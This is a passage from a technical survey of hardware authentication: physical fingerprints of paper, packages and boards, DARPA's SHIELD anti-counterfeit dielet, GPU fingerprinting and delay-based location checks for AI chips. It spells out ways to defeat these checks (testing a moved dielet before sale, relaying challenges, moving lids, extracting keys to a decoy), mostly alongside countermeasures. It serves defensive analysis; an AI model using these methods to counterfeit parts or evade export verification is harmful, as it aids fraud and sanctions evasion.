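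For plastic cards and cardboard, the team calculated a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of two items sharing a fingerprint. This is not an observed error rate, and it doesn't cover worn surfaces or deliberate forgeries. Weiss noted in *Science News* that some of the researchers had financial ties to the start-up making the scanner.

In *Texture to the Rescue*, Toreini, Shahandashti and Hao (2017) shone a light through ordinary office paper and photographed the pattern of fibres with a consumer camera. They took ten photographs of each of 100 sheets from the same pack and converted each photograph into 2,048 bits. Photographs of the same sheet differed in at most 24% of their bits, and photographs of different sheets differed in at least 42%, so any threshold between those figures would have told the sheets apart without error in these photographs.

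The spread of the distances corresponds to 807 independent bits, so with a limit of 40%, a random sheet should pass less than once in 100 million attempts. The estimate for false rejections is much weaker, because a hundred sheets without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

Shining light through the paper distinguished sheets much better than reflecting light off its surface. In a smaller test with ten sheets, Toreini and colleagues also photographed the surface by reflected light. Two photographs of the same surface differed by as much as 48%, while some photographs of different surfaces differed by only 44%, so no threshold could perfectly separate matching surfaces from different ones. They caution that this method used a single photograph from one angle, and that one with several scans might do better.

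Chip packages are usually made of opaque black epoxy, so an inspector has to examine the surface. The results for light shining through paper apply to a label on the chip, not to the chip itself. The plastic cards are a closer comparison, but they are made of a different material and aren't soldered.

### Marks that someone adds

If the material has no suitable pattern of its own, the maker can add one. Pappu lists what arms-control inspectors need from a tag on a weapon. It must be impossible to copy the tag, fool its reader or move it to another weapon without detection. The tag must also be cheap and reliable, reveal nothing beyond what the inspection requires, and not help the other side track the weapon. It can't depend on a secret reading method, because the treaty has to describe the method in full.

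To make a reflective-particle tag, the maker mixes tiny flat crystals into a clear coating and paints it onto the object. Each crystal sends a glint back only when the light comes from the right direction. The inspector photographs the tag with the light in several different places, and the pattern of bright spots changes each time. A printed photograph of the tag would show the same spots every time, so a counterfeiter would have to place a large number of crystals at the right positions and angles.

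DUST Identity, a US company, sells a coating that works on a similar principle, using the positions and orientations of microscopic diamonds as the fingerprint. A buyer should ask for independent tests on the same package material, because the company's figures are a vendor's claims. Researchers have also embedded gold nanoparticles in chip packages and trained neural networks to tell tampering from ordinary wear.

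Plant DNA is a secret label rather than a PUF, because the maker chooses the DNA sequence. According to Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics*, the US Defense Department has tested and used inks containing plant DNA to mark electronic components. The article gives no error rates. Laboratories can routinely copy DNA from a small sample, so someone with a genuine part might be able to swab it, copy the DNA and mark fakes with it. All the ink in a batch also carries the same DNA, so a test of the ink alone can't distinguish two chips marked from the same bottle.

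A radio tag can be peeled off one part and stuck to another, even if nobody can copy the chip inside. To detect this, engineers at MIT mixed metal particles into the glue under a tag. Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, reflect off the particles and reveal their arrangement. Peeling off the tag disturbs the glue, so the tag no longer matches its record.

Other designs build the pattern into the part itself. *Artificial fingerprints engraved through block-copolymers as nanoscale physical unclonable functions* describes a polymer that forms random lines, which serve as a stencil for engraving. The fingerprint is as durable as the material it is engraved in, and scratching it away leaves visible marks.

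*Nanoscale Silicon Fingerprints for Counterfeit Prevention in Microchips* describes a similar pattern in silicon, made by heating a thin metal film to 250 °C until it breaks up, then etching the silicon with the film's help. The paper gives an expected capacity of 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ patterns in about a square micrometre, which is the number of ways to fill a 128 by 128 grid with black or white squares, each about 8 nanometres wide. The true number will be lower because the pattern's continuous lines are up to 140 nanometres wide, so neighbouring squares tend to match. An inspector can read the fingerprint through a protective polymer layer, but needs an electron microscope.

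### Electrical fingerprints of boards and chips

Circuit boards vary too. Their copper tracks differ slightly in width and thickness, and the insulation beneath them is uneven, which affects each track's resistance and how signals travel along it. An inspector can measure chosen tracks before the board leaves the factory and again when it arrives.

Temperature causes errors because copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so warming a track by 13 °C has the same effect as making it 5% narrower. Comparing two tracks on the same board cancels most of this error, as comparing two ring oscillators on the same chip does.

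A board fingerprint identifies only the board, so someone could replace the processor and leave the measured tracks untouched. In *Guided Electromagnetic Wave Technique for IC Authentication*, Ahmed, Perret and colleagues (2020) fingerprinted the chip itself from outside. They sent radio waves along a guide to FPGAs and looked for the effects of manufacturing differences in the response. This was a proof of concept, and a useful scheme would also need evidence that it can distinguish a change of chip from a change in the board or the probe's position.

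### Soldering, heat-sink paste and wear

A chip goes through rougher treatment than a document. Lead-free soldering typically heats it to around 250 °C, well above the 180 °C of the paper test. A technician may then cover the package with thermal paste and clamp a heat sink on top. To read the mark after that, an inspector has to remove the heat sink and wipe off the paste, and both steps can scratch the surface or leave residue on it.

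The table gives the likely weak points of each mark. They follow from the materials and are not test results.

| Mark | What holds it to the part | What could spoil it | What the inspector needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattering token | Glue | Heat, or glue that lets go cleanly | Laser, precise holder and camera |
| Package surface | It is part of the package | Sanding, scratches and paste residue | Laser scanner or camera |
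| Reflective or diamond particles | A clear coating | Scratches, solvents and clouding | Camera with controlled lighting |
| DNA ink | The ink itself | Heat and solvents | A swab and a laboratory |
| Terahertz tag | Glue that is part of the fingerprint | Glue that softens and moves | A terahertz reader |
| Pattern etched in silicon | It is part of the silicon | Grinding, or a package that covers it | Electron microscope |
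| Copper tracks | They are part of the board | Repairs and temperature changes | Electrical probes |

As with the drilled foil in the previous section, a fingerprint can survive the loss of much of its area, because about half of the lost bits still match by chance. If wear destroys a fraction d of the mark and b is the share of wrong bits in the undamaged part, the total share of wrong bits is

(1 − d) × b + d/2.

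With b at 24%, the worst case in the main paper test, and a limit of 40%, the mark can lose 62% of its area and still pass. This tolerance also helps a forger, because a genuine fragment covering the remaining 38% would pass on a fake part if the reader detected it in the right place.

A counterfeiter can also change the silicon under a mark while leaving the mark intact. Many large processors have a metal lid glued over the die. A fingerprint on the lid identifies only the lid, so a counterfeiter who can remove the lid intact can glue it to another processor. A mark across the joint between the lid and the base would be harder to move, because opening the package would break the mark.

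To test a mark for this use, the maker would read it before soldering, after soldering, and again each time a technician removes the heat sink and cleans the surface. The maker would also have to have a skilled person try to transfer the mark.

### Who holds the reader

A remote verifier receives only a file, which could be an old recording. An ordinary surface has one fixed fingerprint, so anyone who has photographed it could send the verifier the same bits. A scattering token is safer because the verifier can choose an unused challenge, as long as nobody has a model that predicts the response. Under Pappu's limit, such a model needs to get only 59% of the bits right, and guessing gets 50%. Pappu acknowledges that tolerating so much noise keeps readers cheap but makes spoofing easier.

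An inspector who brings a trusted reader to the part is in a much stronger position, because an impostor then needs a physical object that scatters the inspector's light correctly, not just a computer model. Rührmair's group considers the patterns too complicated to reproduce physically, even for someone who knows what they look like. That argument is less convincing for a simple photograph taken under fixed lighting, because a good print or a small screen might fool the camera.

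An inspector can check a part in person without connecting to a database. Rührmair and colleagues proposed that the manufacturer measure a few of the token's responses, sign them digitally and print the result next to the token as a barcode of about 1 square centimetre. The inspector checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then measures the token and compares its responses with those in the barcode. Copying the barcode onto a fake doesn't help, because the fake's token won't match. Toreini's group likewise chose a fingerprint small enough to fit in a QR code.

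### Binding a chip to the structure around it

Sandia National Laboratories' *Hardware device to physical structure binding and authentication*, a patent application filed in 2010, proposes a chip that contains its own PUF and receives a value from a second PUF associated with a physical structure, which could be its package or board. A circuit combines the two values, and a cryptographic unit uses the result to answer challenges.

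In a simple version, the chip would correct the errors in both values and compute

key = Hash(internal value, external value).

Moving the chip to another board changes the external value, and putting a different chip on the original board changes the internal one. Either change produces the wrong key, so authentication fails. The verifier needs only the chip's response, not an image of the outside.

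The patent record describes the arrangement but gives no error rates. Requiring both values to be right makes failures more common. If each fails once in a million readings, the combination fails about twice in a million. As with the foil, the connection needs protection, or someone could record the external value on the original board and feed it to the chip on another board. Building the sensor into the chip would make this harder but limit what the chip could measure.

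The binding also makes legitimate repairs harder. Replacing a damaged board changes the key, so the owner needs someone authorised to enrol the repaired unit, and that person could also enrol a counterfeit.

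## DARPA's SHIELD program: an authentication chip inside the package

A manufacturer can put a second, much smaller chip inside a package instead of fingerprinting the outside. In February 2014, DARPA invited proposals for such a chip under its Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) program. The chip, which DARPA called a dielet, was to measure 100 micrometres (0.1 mm) on a side.

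The dielet had to contain a full encryption engine, draw its power from a radio reader and record signs of tampering even while unpowered. It also had to cost less than a cent. DARPA specified that it would have no electrical connection to the host, the chip it protects. A manufacturer could therefore add a dielet without redesigning the host, but the dielet could not examine the host itself.

In *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, Bernstein, Kane and Lantman cite an F-35 fighter component that changes hands 15 times before final installation. They consider tracking custody through such a chain unworkable. With a dielet, the last buyer could check the part without relying on previous owners' records.

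DARPA predicted that a successful dielet would provide "100 percent assurance" against the common kinds of counterfeit. According to IndustryTap, the agency awarded $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to the research institute SRI International and $4.1 million to Draper, an engineering laboratory. Northrop and SRI each designed a dielet.

### One check, from reader to server

In the procedure DARPA outlined, a check goes roughly as follows:

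1. The inspector holds a probe close to the package, and its radio field powers the dielet.
2. The dielet sends its serial number. A phone or similar device connected to the probe passes the number to a central server.
3. The server looks up the dielet's secret key and sends back a challenge, which doesn't need to be encrypted.
4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its own copy of the key and returns the result, together with its sensor readings.
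5. The server does the same calculation, compares the answers and reports whether the part has passed.

The chip and the server use the same key, so the server's keys have to stay secret. SRI kept them in Amazon's key management service and connected the phone to the server through an encrypted link. DARPA expected industry to own the server.

The server can also keep a history. *A Perspective on Security and Trust Requirements for the Future* (Plaks, 2019) lists the date, time and place of each check among the data the server would store. If the same dielet seems to be in Texas and then in Taiwan an hour later, somebody has probably copied its key.

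### Powering a chip this small

A dielet has no room for a battery, so all its power must come through an antenna no wider than the chip. *Near-Field Wireless Power Transfer to and Communication with Chip-Scale Devices* (Arakawa, 2017) explains that the smallest coil in the system limits the coupling between reader and chip. A practical reader would also have to work from at least five coil diameters away, or about half a millimetre for a dielet. Holding the probe slightly to one side weakens the link further.

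DARPA allowed the dielet 50 microwatts of power. Arakawa describes an earlier experimental tag, 200 micrometres on a side, that obtained 100 microwatts at a distance of 1.1 mm. The reader had to transmit about 125 milliwatts, so less than a thousandth of its power reached the tag's circuits in usable form. The dielet needs half as much power as that tag obtained but has only a quarter of its area.

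Zhao, Kuo and colleagues came close to DARPA's target size with the radio described in *A 5.8GHz power-harvesting 116μmx116μm "dielet" near-field radio* (2018). *A Batteryless Padless Crystalless 116 μm × 116 μm Dielet Near-Field Radio* (2020) notes that such a small chip has no space to store energy. The chip therefore has no stored power to finish its calculation if the probe slips. Both papers suggest that a radio this small is feasible, but a SHIELD dielet also needs room for encryption, a key and sensors.

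### The two dielets

SRI's dielet is the better documented of the two. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD)*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, describes a radio chip with two built-in antennas and an engine for AES, a standard encryption method. Each dielet receives a 256-bit key and a 64-bit identifier during its first electrical test, before the maker cuts up the wafer. The same values go into the server's database.

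SRI put a dielet into a small well in the package of a Xilinx FPGA and checked it with an Android device. The check took one to two seconds, including internet delays. Kane and colleagues show the received radio signal and the word "PASS" on the screen, but don't report how many dielets they tested or how often a reading failed.

The dielet's "unclonability" has been attributed to its unique key. This differs from the unclonability of a PUF, because anyone who learns a stored key can program it into another chip.

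Northrop's design did include a PUF. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, Serge Leef, who managed SHIELD in its final stages, compares the PUF reading taken at manufacture to a birth certificate. Plaks shows a floorplan of Northrop's dielet with an area for the PUF and sensor, but also one for memory that the maker can program only once. According to an announcement on Design & Reuse, the memory's 320 bits contain the dielet's identification and encryption key. That is exactly enough for a 64-bit identifier and a 256-bit key like SRI's.

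The PUF therefore wasn't the only source of identity in Northrop's dielet, and may not have supplied the encryption key. The memory occupies just under 0.003 square millimetres, nearly a third of the dielet, and uses 10 of the 50 microwatts. Replacing the stored key with the PUF could have saved most of that space, but error correction would have needed some of it.

| | SRI | Northrop Grumman |
| --- | --- | --- |
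| Process | 28 nm | 14 nm |
| Thickness | 30 µm | 20 µm |
| Stored identity | 256-bit key and 64-bit identifier | 320 bits for the key and identifier |
| PUF | None described | Yes, alongside the stored key |
| Tamper sensing | Required by DARPA, but with few published details | Heat sensor planned with Sandia |
| Published demonstration | Dielet in a packaged FPGA passes a check | Trials with planted counterfeits planned |

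The thicknesses come from Bernstein and colleagues for SRI and from *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”* for Northrop.

Plaks also reports that the first version of a Defense Department PUF failed, and credits the data to SHIELD. The PUF's output voltages should have been spread evenly over their range, but most were close to zero. Plaks attributes this to the layout, because the behaviour of very small transistors depends partly on what lies next to them. Every copy of a chip has the same layout, so the error repeats from chip to chip.

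If a circuit turned such voltages into bits and 90% came out as 0, two dielets would differ in only 18% of their bits, instead of 50%. Each bit would contain about 0.15 bits of min-entropy. The designers may have fixed this in a later version, but Plaks gives no results for one.

### What the sensors can record

DARPA wanted the dielet to record attempts to image the host, remove its lid or take it off a circuit board. Since the dielet has no power most of the time, each sensor has to undergo a lasting physical change that the dielet can measure at the next check, and nobody should be able to reset the sensor.

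RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) describes Northrop's heat sensor, a thin film under development at Sandia whose electrical resistance changes after exposure to at least 220 °C. Removing a chip from a board can take that much heat, so a part sold as new shouldn't show the change. The article also gives the threshold as 392 °F, which is 200 °C, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

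Both temperatures are well above 183 °C, the melting point of traditional tin-lead solder, so someone who carefully removed chips from an old board might not trip the sensor. A factory that uses lead-free solder will trip it when installing a genuine chip. The heat record is therefore most useful before assembly. After that, the server needs a record of when the factory soldered the part, or the sensor has to count how many times it has been hot, which RFID Journal mentions as a possibility.

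X-rays pose a similar problem because manufacturers use them to inspect solder joints hidden under a chip. Plaks shows equipment at Draper for exposing sensors to X-rays, along with a chart of a sensor's voltage against the dose. The slides don't include the sensor's rates of missed attacks and false alarms. An inspector needs both rates to decide what to do with a part whose key is right but whose sensor has tripped.

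### The try-and-check attack

The sensors are also supposed to deter counterfeiters from moving a genuine dielet to a fake chip. A counterfeiter shouldn't be able to tell whether the move has tripped a sensor, so selling the fake would risk setting off an alarm at the server. However, Jin and van Dijk (2019), in *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, found that the example protocol in DARPA's call for proposals let the counterfeiter find out before selling the chip.

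In that protocol, the dielet answers a challenge C with two encrypted values:

R = Enc(C) ‖ Enc(S).

S is the sensor status, and ‖ means that one value follows the other. The encryption is deterministic, so the same input and key always give the same output. As van Dijk, Haider and colleagues (2017), in *RSA Background and Timing Attack*, explain, a thief can exploit this without knowing the key:

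1. Send a challenge to the dielet while it is still on the genuine chip, and record the response.
2. Move the dielet to a counterfeit.
3. Send the same challenge again and compare the responses.

If the responses match, S hasn't changed and the counterfeit is safe to sell. If they differ, the thief throws the counterfeit away. The thief never learns what S contains. The server isn't involved in either query, so it has no record of the attempt.

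If moving a dielet trips its sensor nine times in ten, a thief who moved 100 dielets and sold all the fakes would set off about 90 alarms. By checking the fakes first and selling only the ten or so that passed, the thief would set off none. Better sensors would make the thief use up more dielets for each success, but they wouldn't expose the thief.

Destroying ten genuine chips to sell one fake is usually unprofitable. But broken chips would work equally well as donors, because a dielet doesn't depend on its host and can keep working after the host fails. To detect this, the server would need a record that the donor had already been in use. Cost also matters less to a saboteur who is willing to destroy ten good chips to get one altered chip into a weapon.

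### A response that never repeats

Jin and van Dijk fix this by adding a counter n, which goes up at every authentication and never returns to an earlier value:

R = Enc(C ‖ n) ⊕ (S ‖ 0…0).

The dielet encrypts the challenge and counter together, then XORs the result with the zero-padded sensor status. The server has the key, so it can compute the same encrypted value and remove it to recover the sensor status.

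Here is a toy version with 8-bit blocks and four sensors. If the third sensor has tripped, the padded status is 00100000. Suppose the encrypted challenge and counter come to 10110100. Then

the dielet sends 10110100 ⊕ 00100000 = 10010100

the server recovers 10010100 ⊕ 10110100 = 00100000.

The four zeros at the end confirm that the dielet used the right key, and the first four bits show which sensor has tripped. If a thief repeats the challenge, the counter is higher and the encrypted value might be 01101001. The dielet then sends 01001001. The response has changed although the sensors haven't, so the thief learns nothing by comparing the two responses.

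The counter also reveals unofficial queries. If it reads 7 after one recorded check and 10 after the next, someone has queried the dielet twice in between.

The new protocol sends 258 bits instead of the 448 in DARPA's example, needs one encryption instead of two, and halves the number of exchanges with the server. Dropping one 128-bit AES block accounts for most of the reduction in bits sent. The extra hardware is 64 bits of permanent memory, an 8-bit counter, a random number generator made from a single SRAM cell, and some control logic. Together with a secure way to initialise dielets, this hardware takes up about 4% of the permitted area in a 32-nanometre process.

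The counter stops at a maximum. This limits how many power measurements an attacker can collect while the dielet is encrypting, but it also lets a vandal use up the remaining checks. DARPA was willing to lose individual dielets this way. To protect whole batches, Jin and van Dijk added a separate read-out step before authentication.

Their formula doesn't by itself stop someone from altering the response on its way to the server. Flipping a bit in the status part of R flips the same bit in the status that the server recovers. An attacker who could intercept the radio signal could hide the alarm if they knew that moving a dielet always tripped the heat sensor. DARPA's formula is also vulnerable because Enc(S) doesn't depend on the challenge. An interceptor could record Enc(S) before tampering and substitute it for the new value at every later check. A message authentication code covering the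 challenge, counter and status would prevent both attacks.

The try-and-check attack applies to DARPA's example but may not apply to the dielets that SRI and Northrop built. The layout of SRI's prototype in Plaks's slides seems to include a random number generator, which could make each response different, but that doesn't show which protocol the prototype used. *A Strong Mutual Authentication Protocol for SHIELD* (Ozcanhan and Turksonmez, 2020) proposes another protocol, in which the dielet and the server authenticate each other. If a dielet responds only to a server that has proved its identity, a thief can't test it in private.

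### What a passing dielet proves

Passing the authentication check shows that something with the right key answered the challenge and reported an acceptable sensor status. How well it also shows that the host component is genuine depends on how firmly the dielet is attached to it and on what happened before enrolment.

Plaks lists structures that destroy the dielet if someone tries to remove it. An attacker might avoid triggering them by cutting out the part of the package around the dielet and gluing it into a fake. The dielet would stay in its original plastic, and slow, cool cutting might keep light and heat from reaching the sensors. A convincing test of the fragile structures would have to include such attempts, but the tests in Plaks's slides cover only X-rays and radio waves.

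An attacker could also open the dielet and read its key from the memory, much as Zonenberg's group read antifuses in a 40-nanometre chip. The attacker could then put the key in a copy that is wider than 100 micrometres and costs more than a cent, because a radio check doesn't show the size of the chip inside the package. But each key belongs to one host, so a thousand fakes with the same key would all have the same serial number, which the server's history should reveal.

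In a relay attack, an impostor passes the challenge to a genuine dielet elsewhere and returns its answer. SRI's check took at least a second, so the extra delay would be hard for the server to detect. Hiding the necessary radio link inside a fake chip would be difficult. A dishonest seller who carries out the check for a distant buyer can cheat much more easily, by holding the probe to a different, genuine chip. The buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, therefore has to hold the probe.

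The identity also depends on whoever installs the dielets. In Bernstein and colleagues' proposed supply model, a chip maker sends finished products to a SHIELD facility, which adds the dielets and then returns the products or ships them to a distributor. If a counterfeit gets into the shipment on the way to the facility, it will be given a genuine dielet. Leef also describes the server recording which dielet belongs to which part, but this record is only as accurate as the information the installer provides.

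Theft of unused dielets is another risk. Jin and van Dijk consider the journey from the dielet factory to the installer the main danger during initialisation. In their scheme, dielets generate their own keys and serial numbers on the wafer, and activation has two phases, so the two facilities have to be trustworthy but the carrier between them doesn't.

Like any identity check, a dielet can't detect a backdoor in the host's design. It also doesn't show whether the host still works. Bernstein and colleagues suggest tying the identity to the host's silicon by putting the dielet's circuit into unused space on the host chip. A thief then couldn't move the identity without moving the chip. However, the manufacturer would have to change the host's design, which the separate dielet was meant to avoid.

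### The price of a cent

The one-cent price appears in the published record only as a target. DARPA asked for less than a cent in 2014. Its *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) still described the 100,000 transistors, the power limit and the price as goals the dielet would meet if development succeeded. The chips in the article's photographs were dummies for practising how to cut, sort and place such small pieces. A Northrop talk announced by CALCE, an electronics research centre at the University of Maryland, also gave a target of about 1 cent.

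*Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?*, published by Route Fifty in January 2019, reported that Leef was still aiming for a cost of one cent per dielet while DARPA tested two prototypes. Leef told AFCEA that the dielet "costs less than one penny", compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. Neither article gives the order size needed to get that price.

The silicon itself could be cheap. RFID Journal reports that Northrop expected to cut 3.5 million dielets from a 300 mm wafer. The wafer has room for about 7 million dielet-sized squares, so the gaps for cutting must take up roughly half of it. At a cent each, the 3.5 million dielets would bring in $35,000 if they all worked.

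Programming and checking each dielet separately is harder to fit into that budget. At one second per dielet, a tester would need 40 days for a single wafer. The maker therefore has to process many at once, which is easier if the dielets generate their own keys. The target also excludes the cost of placing the dielet in a package, shipping parts to and from the facility, equipping inspectors with probes and running the server for as long as the parts are in use.

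### How far SHIELD got

RFID Journal reported in 2016 that Northrop planned to have 1,000 working dielets by January 2018. A year of demonstrations would follow, including trials that mixed counterfeits with genuine parts to test whether SHIELD could detect them. Production could then begin in 2019.

Those trials would have been the best test of the whole system. Plaks and Leef both described the technology in 2019 but gave no detection or false alarm rates. Leef told AFCEA that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6 on the usual nine-point scale, which means that a prototype has worked in a realistic environment but isn't yet a finished product. The claim is plausible for the basic exchange between dielet, reader and server, since SRI had shown one working in a packaged chip. It is harder to judge for the sensors and the structures that should prevent removal.

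DARPA and its contractors were also looking for users. In their 2018 presentation, Bernstein and colleagues invited partners to help bring SHIELD to the electronics industry. Leef mentioned, without naming them, a large defence contractor, a new military platform and semiconductor companies that might license the technology. Leef also suggested medicines, rare wines and luxury goods as other markets.

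DARPA's program page now lists SHIELD as complete, which means that the research program has ended but not that the military uses dielets. The page names no adopter, and the program's public material shows no sign that Northrop began production, which it had hoped to do in 2019.

Leef's next program at DARPA, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, set out to create design tools that automatically add security circuits to the host chip. These circuits would protect against threats including reverse engineering, malicious circuits and attacks that measure a chip's emissions. A separate dielet can't provide that protection, because it has no connection to the circuits under attack.

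## Telling one GPU from another by physical differences

A GPU already running in a data centre has no dielet in its package, and nobody can add a PUF circuit to its silicon. Researchers have therefore looked for manufacturing differences that ordinary software can measure on unmodified GPUs.

### Start-up memory

Large processors contain plenty of SRAM, but software can use its start-up pattern only if it reads the memory before anything else writes to it. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, tried to do this on AMD desktop processors. They chose vector registers, small stores inside the processor that start-up code seldom uses.

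When the operating system read the registers, some held scraps of text such as "GNU core", left by the program that loads the operating system. Reading them from within that program gave zeros and a fixed fill pattern. The team then modified the BIOS, the first code that a user can change, to read the registers, and every register read zero. They also removed the instructions that clear the cache, but the processor still wiped it before the first read.

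On an Nvidia GTX 295 graphics card, by contrast, a short program could read nearly all of the shared memory. The card has two graphics processors, each with 30 multiprocessors that have 16 kilobytes of shared memory apiece. Across 17 devices, readings from different devices differed in 40% to 60% of their bits, while repeated readings from the same device differed in about 5%. That is easily good enough for a PUF, and each processor's almost 4 million bits are far more than a key generator needs.

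Then the team updated the Nvidia driver, and the new version cleared much of the memory. A newer Nvidia card gave no start-up data, and ATI cards never had. Vendors have good reason to clear this memory, because otherwise one program can read data another left behind. Van Aubel and colleagues add that the pattern, like that of any weak PUF, would have to stay inside the chip, because otherwise anyone with full control of the computer could read it.

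### Core speeds and computing errors

*A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations*, presented by Li, Fu and Luo at the CCS security conference in 2015, proposes identifying a GPU by the speeds of its many small cores. The design picks 128 of the 2,880 cores and compares each one's speed with three fixed thresholds, which divide the expected range into four equally likely bands. Each core therefore supplies two bits, giving 256 in total. The chosen cores are spread over the chip because neighbours tend to have similar speeds.

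The design needs a timing circuit in every core, so it can't identify a GPU that lacks these circuits, although the poster describes it as a fingerprint of commodity GPUs. The poster reports that the fastest core on a chip can be 2.2 times as fast as the slowest, but gives no identification accuracy.

The fixed thresholds are also a weakness. If a whole chip runs slow by one standard deviation, 63% of its cores fall into the lowest band instead of 25%. The design XORs each core's bits with its core number, which makes the output look more balanced but no harder to guess, because the core numbers are public. Li and colleagues leave the problem of how cores slow with age to later work.

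Forlin, Husemann and colleagues (2020), in *G-PUF*, describe software that uses a GPU's errors as its signature and needs no extra circuits. They report a reliability of 90.09% and a uniformity of 55.61%. If those figures mean, as usual, that about 10% of bits change between readings and 56% are ones, the example key generator from earlier sections could correct the errors. The bias is the bigger problem, because the generator would keep only about 51 of the 128 secret bits it needs, by the same calculation as for biased SRAM. A GPU in normal use also makes very few errors, so the method presumably has to provoke them, which a data-centre operator may not want.

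### Fingerprints taken through a browser

Much of the other work comes from privacy research. A website that can recognise a visitor's GPU can track that person even after they delete their cookies. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, describes a web page that draws a set of points using the GPU's execution units in parallel. One unit gets a slow calculation, while the others return a fixed value immediately. The drawing takes as long as its slowest unit, so the page builds a profile of the units' speeds by moving the slow calculation from point to point and timing each drawing.

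WebGPU, a newer browser interface, lets a page run general computations on the GPU without drawing anything. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren start up to 256 threads (copies of a small program running at once) that compete for a lock. Each thread that gets the lock records its place in the order. On four identical phones, this was 310 times faster than the drawing method and 1.8 times as accurate. On six identical PCs with Nvidia cards, it was 16 times faster and up to 1.5 times as accurate. No accuracy was much above 60%, while guessing among the six PCs would be right 17% of the time.

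*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) used a similar race to pick out the right device from a pool of 500 in 70% of cases. The study collected over 2 million fingerprints and found that the accuracy held up under various device conditions. That accuracy is more than enough for a website that fingerprints its visitors, but a verifier who acted on such results would wrongly accuse three in ten honest owners.

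### How response time limits location

Interest in fingerprinting data-centre GPUs comes largely from attempts to check where they are. In a delay-based check, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it and replies, and the landmark times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

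greatest distance = 100 km × (response time − computing time), with both times in milliseconds.

If a reply takes 9 milliseconds and the chip needs 1 millisecond to sign, the chip is within 800 kilometres of the landmark by fibre. Timing replies to more landmarks narrows down the area. Slowing the reply makes the chip look farther away, so an owner can make its location less precise but can't make it seem closer than it is.

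Internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so the landmark has to accept replies much slower than the fastest possible one. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner with a fast private line could use that allowance to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Anyone who takes control of a landmark can also forge the times. The check works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse.

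In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of this allowance for a GPU with a 5G radio inside its package. They set the time limit so that one honest reply in a thousand would be too late. On ordinary 5G, that limit was 39 milliseconds above the fastest honest reply, and the verifier could be sure of catching a relay attack only when the chip was at least about 2,000 kilometres away. A low-latency 5G service cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds and the distance to 300 kilometres. No such GPU exists yet, but in any timing check, allowing for slow honest replies makes relays to nearby chips harder to catch.

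Simpler versions are already in development. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes delay-based checks as the most promising approach and a software-only version as feasible. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tool for verifying the identity and location of its chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

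A timed reply locates whatever device holds the signing key, so an owner who extracted the key could leave it in a cheap decoy near the landmark and ship the GPU abroad. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia doesn't design its key protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. They propose that the GPU answer with a physical fingerprint instead.

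### A race to increment a counter

Their method builds on the race devised by Hohentanner and colleagues. A GPU has many streaming multiprocessors, each running its own threads. In every round of the race, one thread per multiprocessor waits briefly and then adds 1 to a shared counter. The hardware lets only one thread change the counter at a time, so the number each thread reads gives its place in the queue.

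A seed, which is the challenge, determines which thread takes part and how long it waits. Here is an invented round with three multiprocessors on two GPUs:

| Multiprocessor | Delay set by the seed | Number read on GPU A | Number read on GPU B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 cycles | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 cycles | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 31 cycles | 0 | 1 |

Multiprocessor 2 waits so long that it comes last on both GPUs, which doesn't help distinguish them. The other two nearly tie, so a tiny difference in how quickly they reach the counter decides their order. A new seed produces near-ties between other multiprocessors. As in an arbiter PUF, noise can most easily change the results of these near-ties.

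The program warms up the GPU, runs many rounds, resynchronizing the multiprocessors at intervals, and then joins all the numbers into one fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the verifier adds up the differences between corresponding numbers. In the table, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud marketplace and ran the program on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For every GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks, then repeated the analysis with other splits. For each check, the verifier picked the GPU whose enrolled fingerprint was closest.

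A single run identified the right GPU in 98.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). These results, on GPUs of a single model, are much better than the browser results and required no machine learning. In another experiment with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

### What 24 GPUs can show

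The confidence intervals describe repeated runs on these 24 GPUs and are much less informative about other GPUs. By the formula used earlier for reliability tests, the method could still fail to recognise up to 12% of all H200s even though it succeeded on 24 out of 24.

Lookalikes are a bigger concern. Even if none of the 276 pairs among the 24 GPUs were alike, and the pairs were independent, the chance that two random GPUs are alike could be as high as 1.1%. At 1%, an owner with 1,000 GPUs would have about ten possible stand-ins for any one of them, and a population of a million would contain about 10,000. The chance per pair would have to be one in 100 million for a given chip to have only a 1% chance of a lookalike among a million others. A stand-in would also need to match on new seeds. Such matches may be far rarer, but the main experiment used only two seeds.

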